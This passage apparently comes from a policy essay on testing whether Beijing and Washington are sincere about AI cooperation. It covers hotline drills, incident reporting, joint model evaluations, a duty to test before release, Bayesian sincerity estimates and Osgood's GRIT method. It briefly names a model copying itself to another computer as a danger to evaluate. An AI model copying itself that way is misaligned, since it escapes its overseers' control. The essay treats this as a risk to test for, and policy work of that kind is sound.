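Once the channel has staff, either side could send a practice warning on a day of its choice within an agreed month. The receiver would have an hour to reply and a day to put a technical expert on the line. A government that wants the channel only for show can publish a telephone number but is less likely to train people to answer it. A late reply would usually mean poor organisation, so the two sides should repeat the drill before drawing conclusions. Refusing even a drill with a date fixed in advance would suggest that the government does not intend to use the channel.

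#### Prompt notice of a real incident

This step tests conduct. A government passes if it reports a serious incident within 72 hours, before journalists find it, and includes details that embarrass it or one of its companies. An insincere government would usually prefer to keep quiet. A late report is ambiguous because a company may have hidden the incident from its own government. Silence counts as a failure only if the observer later learns that the incident happened and officials knew about it. Otherwise, a country with no incidents would look worse than one that reported many.

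#### A joint evaluation

The two governments would choose one danger, such as a model copying itself to another computer, and agree on how to test for it. Each would then let the other's specialists run the test on a model already on sale, without giving them access to its weights. An independent customer could repeat part of the test, which would make it harder to submit a weakened model. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and this test would fit that description.

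A government that accepts the test gives up some control over what the world learns about its companies' products. If a government refuses because the test would expose dangerous techniques, it should be able to suggest a subject that is safer to test. If it refuses three different subjects in a row, that explanation becomes hard to believe.

#### A duty to test before release

Abiri argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. One test based on that idea would have each government require its leading companies to check new models for one agreed danger and hold back any that failed, with both countries' rules taking effect on the same day. This test comes closest to the hypothesis because each government would be accepting a small limit on its own best models.

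The duty should also cover models that companies supply to the armed forces. If a government accepts the duty but asks for a military exemption, its answer is mixed and belongs in the same category as delay.

#### What the answers would show

The table gives the author's estimates of how many states of each kind would accept, delay or refuse. The last two columns show how each answer would change the estimates of 37% for Beijing and 28% for Washington. For incidents, the three answers are prompt notice, late notice and known silence.

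| Test | Sincere states: accept / delay / refuse | Insincere states: accept / delay / refuse | Beijing's 37% becomes | Washington's 28% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed channel | 70 / 20 / 10% | 50 / 30 / 20% | 45 / 28 / 23% | 35 / 21 / 16% |
| Drill | 65 / 25 / 10% | 40 / 35 / 25% | 49 / 29 / 19% | 39 / 22 / 14% |
| Notice of an incident | 50 / 30 / 20% | 15 / 35 / 50% | 66 / 33 / 19% | 57 / 25 / 14% |
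| Joint evaluation | 50 / 30 / 20% | 20 / 40 / 40% | 59 / 30 / 23% | 50 / 23 / 16% |
| Duty to test before release | 40 / 40 / 20% | 10 / 45 / 45% | 70 / 34 / 21% | 61 / 26 / 15% |

The incident and evaluation tests are stricter than the similarly named requests in the earlier table on access, so fewer states of either kind would pass them.

One acceptance would still leave plenty of doubt, so a government should plan a sequence of requests. Suppose Beijing accepted the staffed channel, the joint evaluation and the duty to test. If the three answers were independent, the estimated probability that Beijing is sincere would rise from 37% to 89%. But a state that has accepted the first two requests will find it awkward to refuse the third, whatever its motives. If that lowered the likelihood ratios for the last two acceptances from 2.5 and 4 to 1.8 and 2.5, the estimate would rise to only 79%.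 With these lower ratios, the same answers from Washington would raise the estimate of its sincerity from 28% to 71%.

The country proposing a test must be willing to take it too. If Washington asks for notice of every Chinese incident but keeps American military errors out of the agreement, a refusal from Beijing will reveal very little about China's intentions, though the proposal itself will be some evidence of Washington's.

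Events will also provide unplanned tests of each side's sincerity. Congress planned in December to add measures on China to its annual defence bill, including tighter oversight of chip licences and of access to restricted chips through cloud services, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If Beijing responds to the bill by suspending only the AI talks, the estimate of its sincerity should fall. If it suspends all economic contacts, the estimate should change much less, because the AI talks will have stopped as a result of sharing a framework with trade. The same reasoning applies to Washington if it walks out after the two sides fail to extend the truce.

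The two governments could make later evidence clearer by separating the AI talks from the trade consultations. Their military contacts already offer a model. The working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the group on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the week the new chip rule took effect. Specialists ran both meetings. An AI group with its own staff and calendar would be less likely to continue or stop because of soybeans or tariffs.

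### Small steps while the answer is uncertain

A government has to act before all these answers arrive. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a method for rivals in that position in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. It works roughly like this:

1. A government announces a small friendly step, with a date, and explains that it is part of a wider effort to reduce tension.
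2. It takes the step on time, even if the rival has promised nothing.
3. It invites the rival to respond but lets the rival choose how.
4. It makes the step easy to check.
5. It takes a somewhat larger step if the rival responds, and retaliates in proportion if the rival takes advantage.

Throughout, the government keeps enough strength to defend itself, so no single step can ruin it. Under GRIT, unlike in ordinary bargaining, the government takes the first step without waiting for an agreement. That helps when each side refuses to go first, or when negotiators spend months arguing over whether two concessions are equal.

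President John F. Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states held back too. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up their hotline, and in August they signed the partial ban on nuclear tests. The sequence fits Osgood's theory but doesn't prove it. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders the previous October, and their diplomats were already discussing the hotline before Kennedy spoke.

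Washington might begin by giving Beijing a technical account of the Hugging Face attack, which would reveal few new secrets because the attack is already public. It could then name the people staffing its end of the channel and promise to report incidents from a fixed date. Alternatively, Beijing could go first by describing a failure in a Chinese model or naming the office that will handle its end of the channel. If the other side responded, the next step might be to delay the release of one model briefly while specialists from both countries tested it.

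A rule for when to stop limits how much a government loses if an insincere rival accepts each concession and keeps racing. Suppose 70% of sincere rivals and 30% of insincere ones would reciprocate a given step. If Washington starts with a 37% estimate of Beijing's sincerity, a reciprocated step raises it to 58%. One unanswered step instead lowers it to 20%, and a second lowers it to 10%. A government that stops after two unanswered steps loses only what it conceded in those steps. It would also give up on about 9% of sincere rivals (0.3 × 0.3), perhaps because their officials were slow to agree on a response. Osgood would have continued for longer, which gives up on fewer sincere rivals but concedes more to insincere ones.

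A patient deceiver is harder to guard against because it can answer every small step and then cheat on a large one. In Kydd's model of reassurance, steps small enough to be safe are often too small to reveal a rival's type, and this is usually true of Osgood's first steps. A string of answered gestures should therefore raise the estimate that the rival is sincere by less than multiplying the evidence from each gesture would imply. The government should also limit each new step to one whose loss it could survive if the rival had been pretending all along.

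Some steps in AI cooperation are poor choices because a government cannot undo them. It can resume a paused training run or stop sending incident reports, but it cannot make a rival forget a technique for making models more capable. Early steps should therefore involve pauses, warnings and information that is already partly public, and governments should not share such techniques even after the rival has responded well several times.
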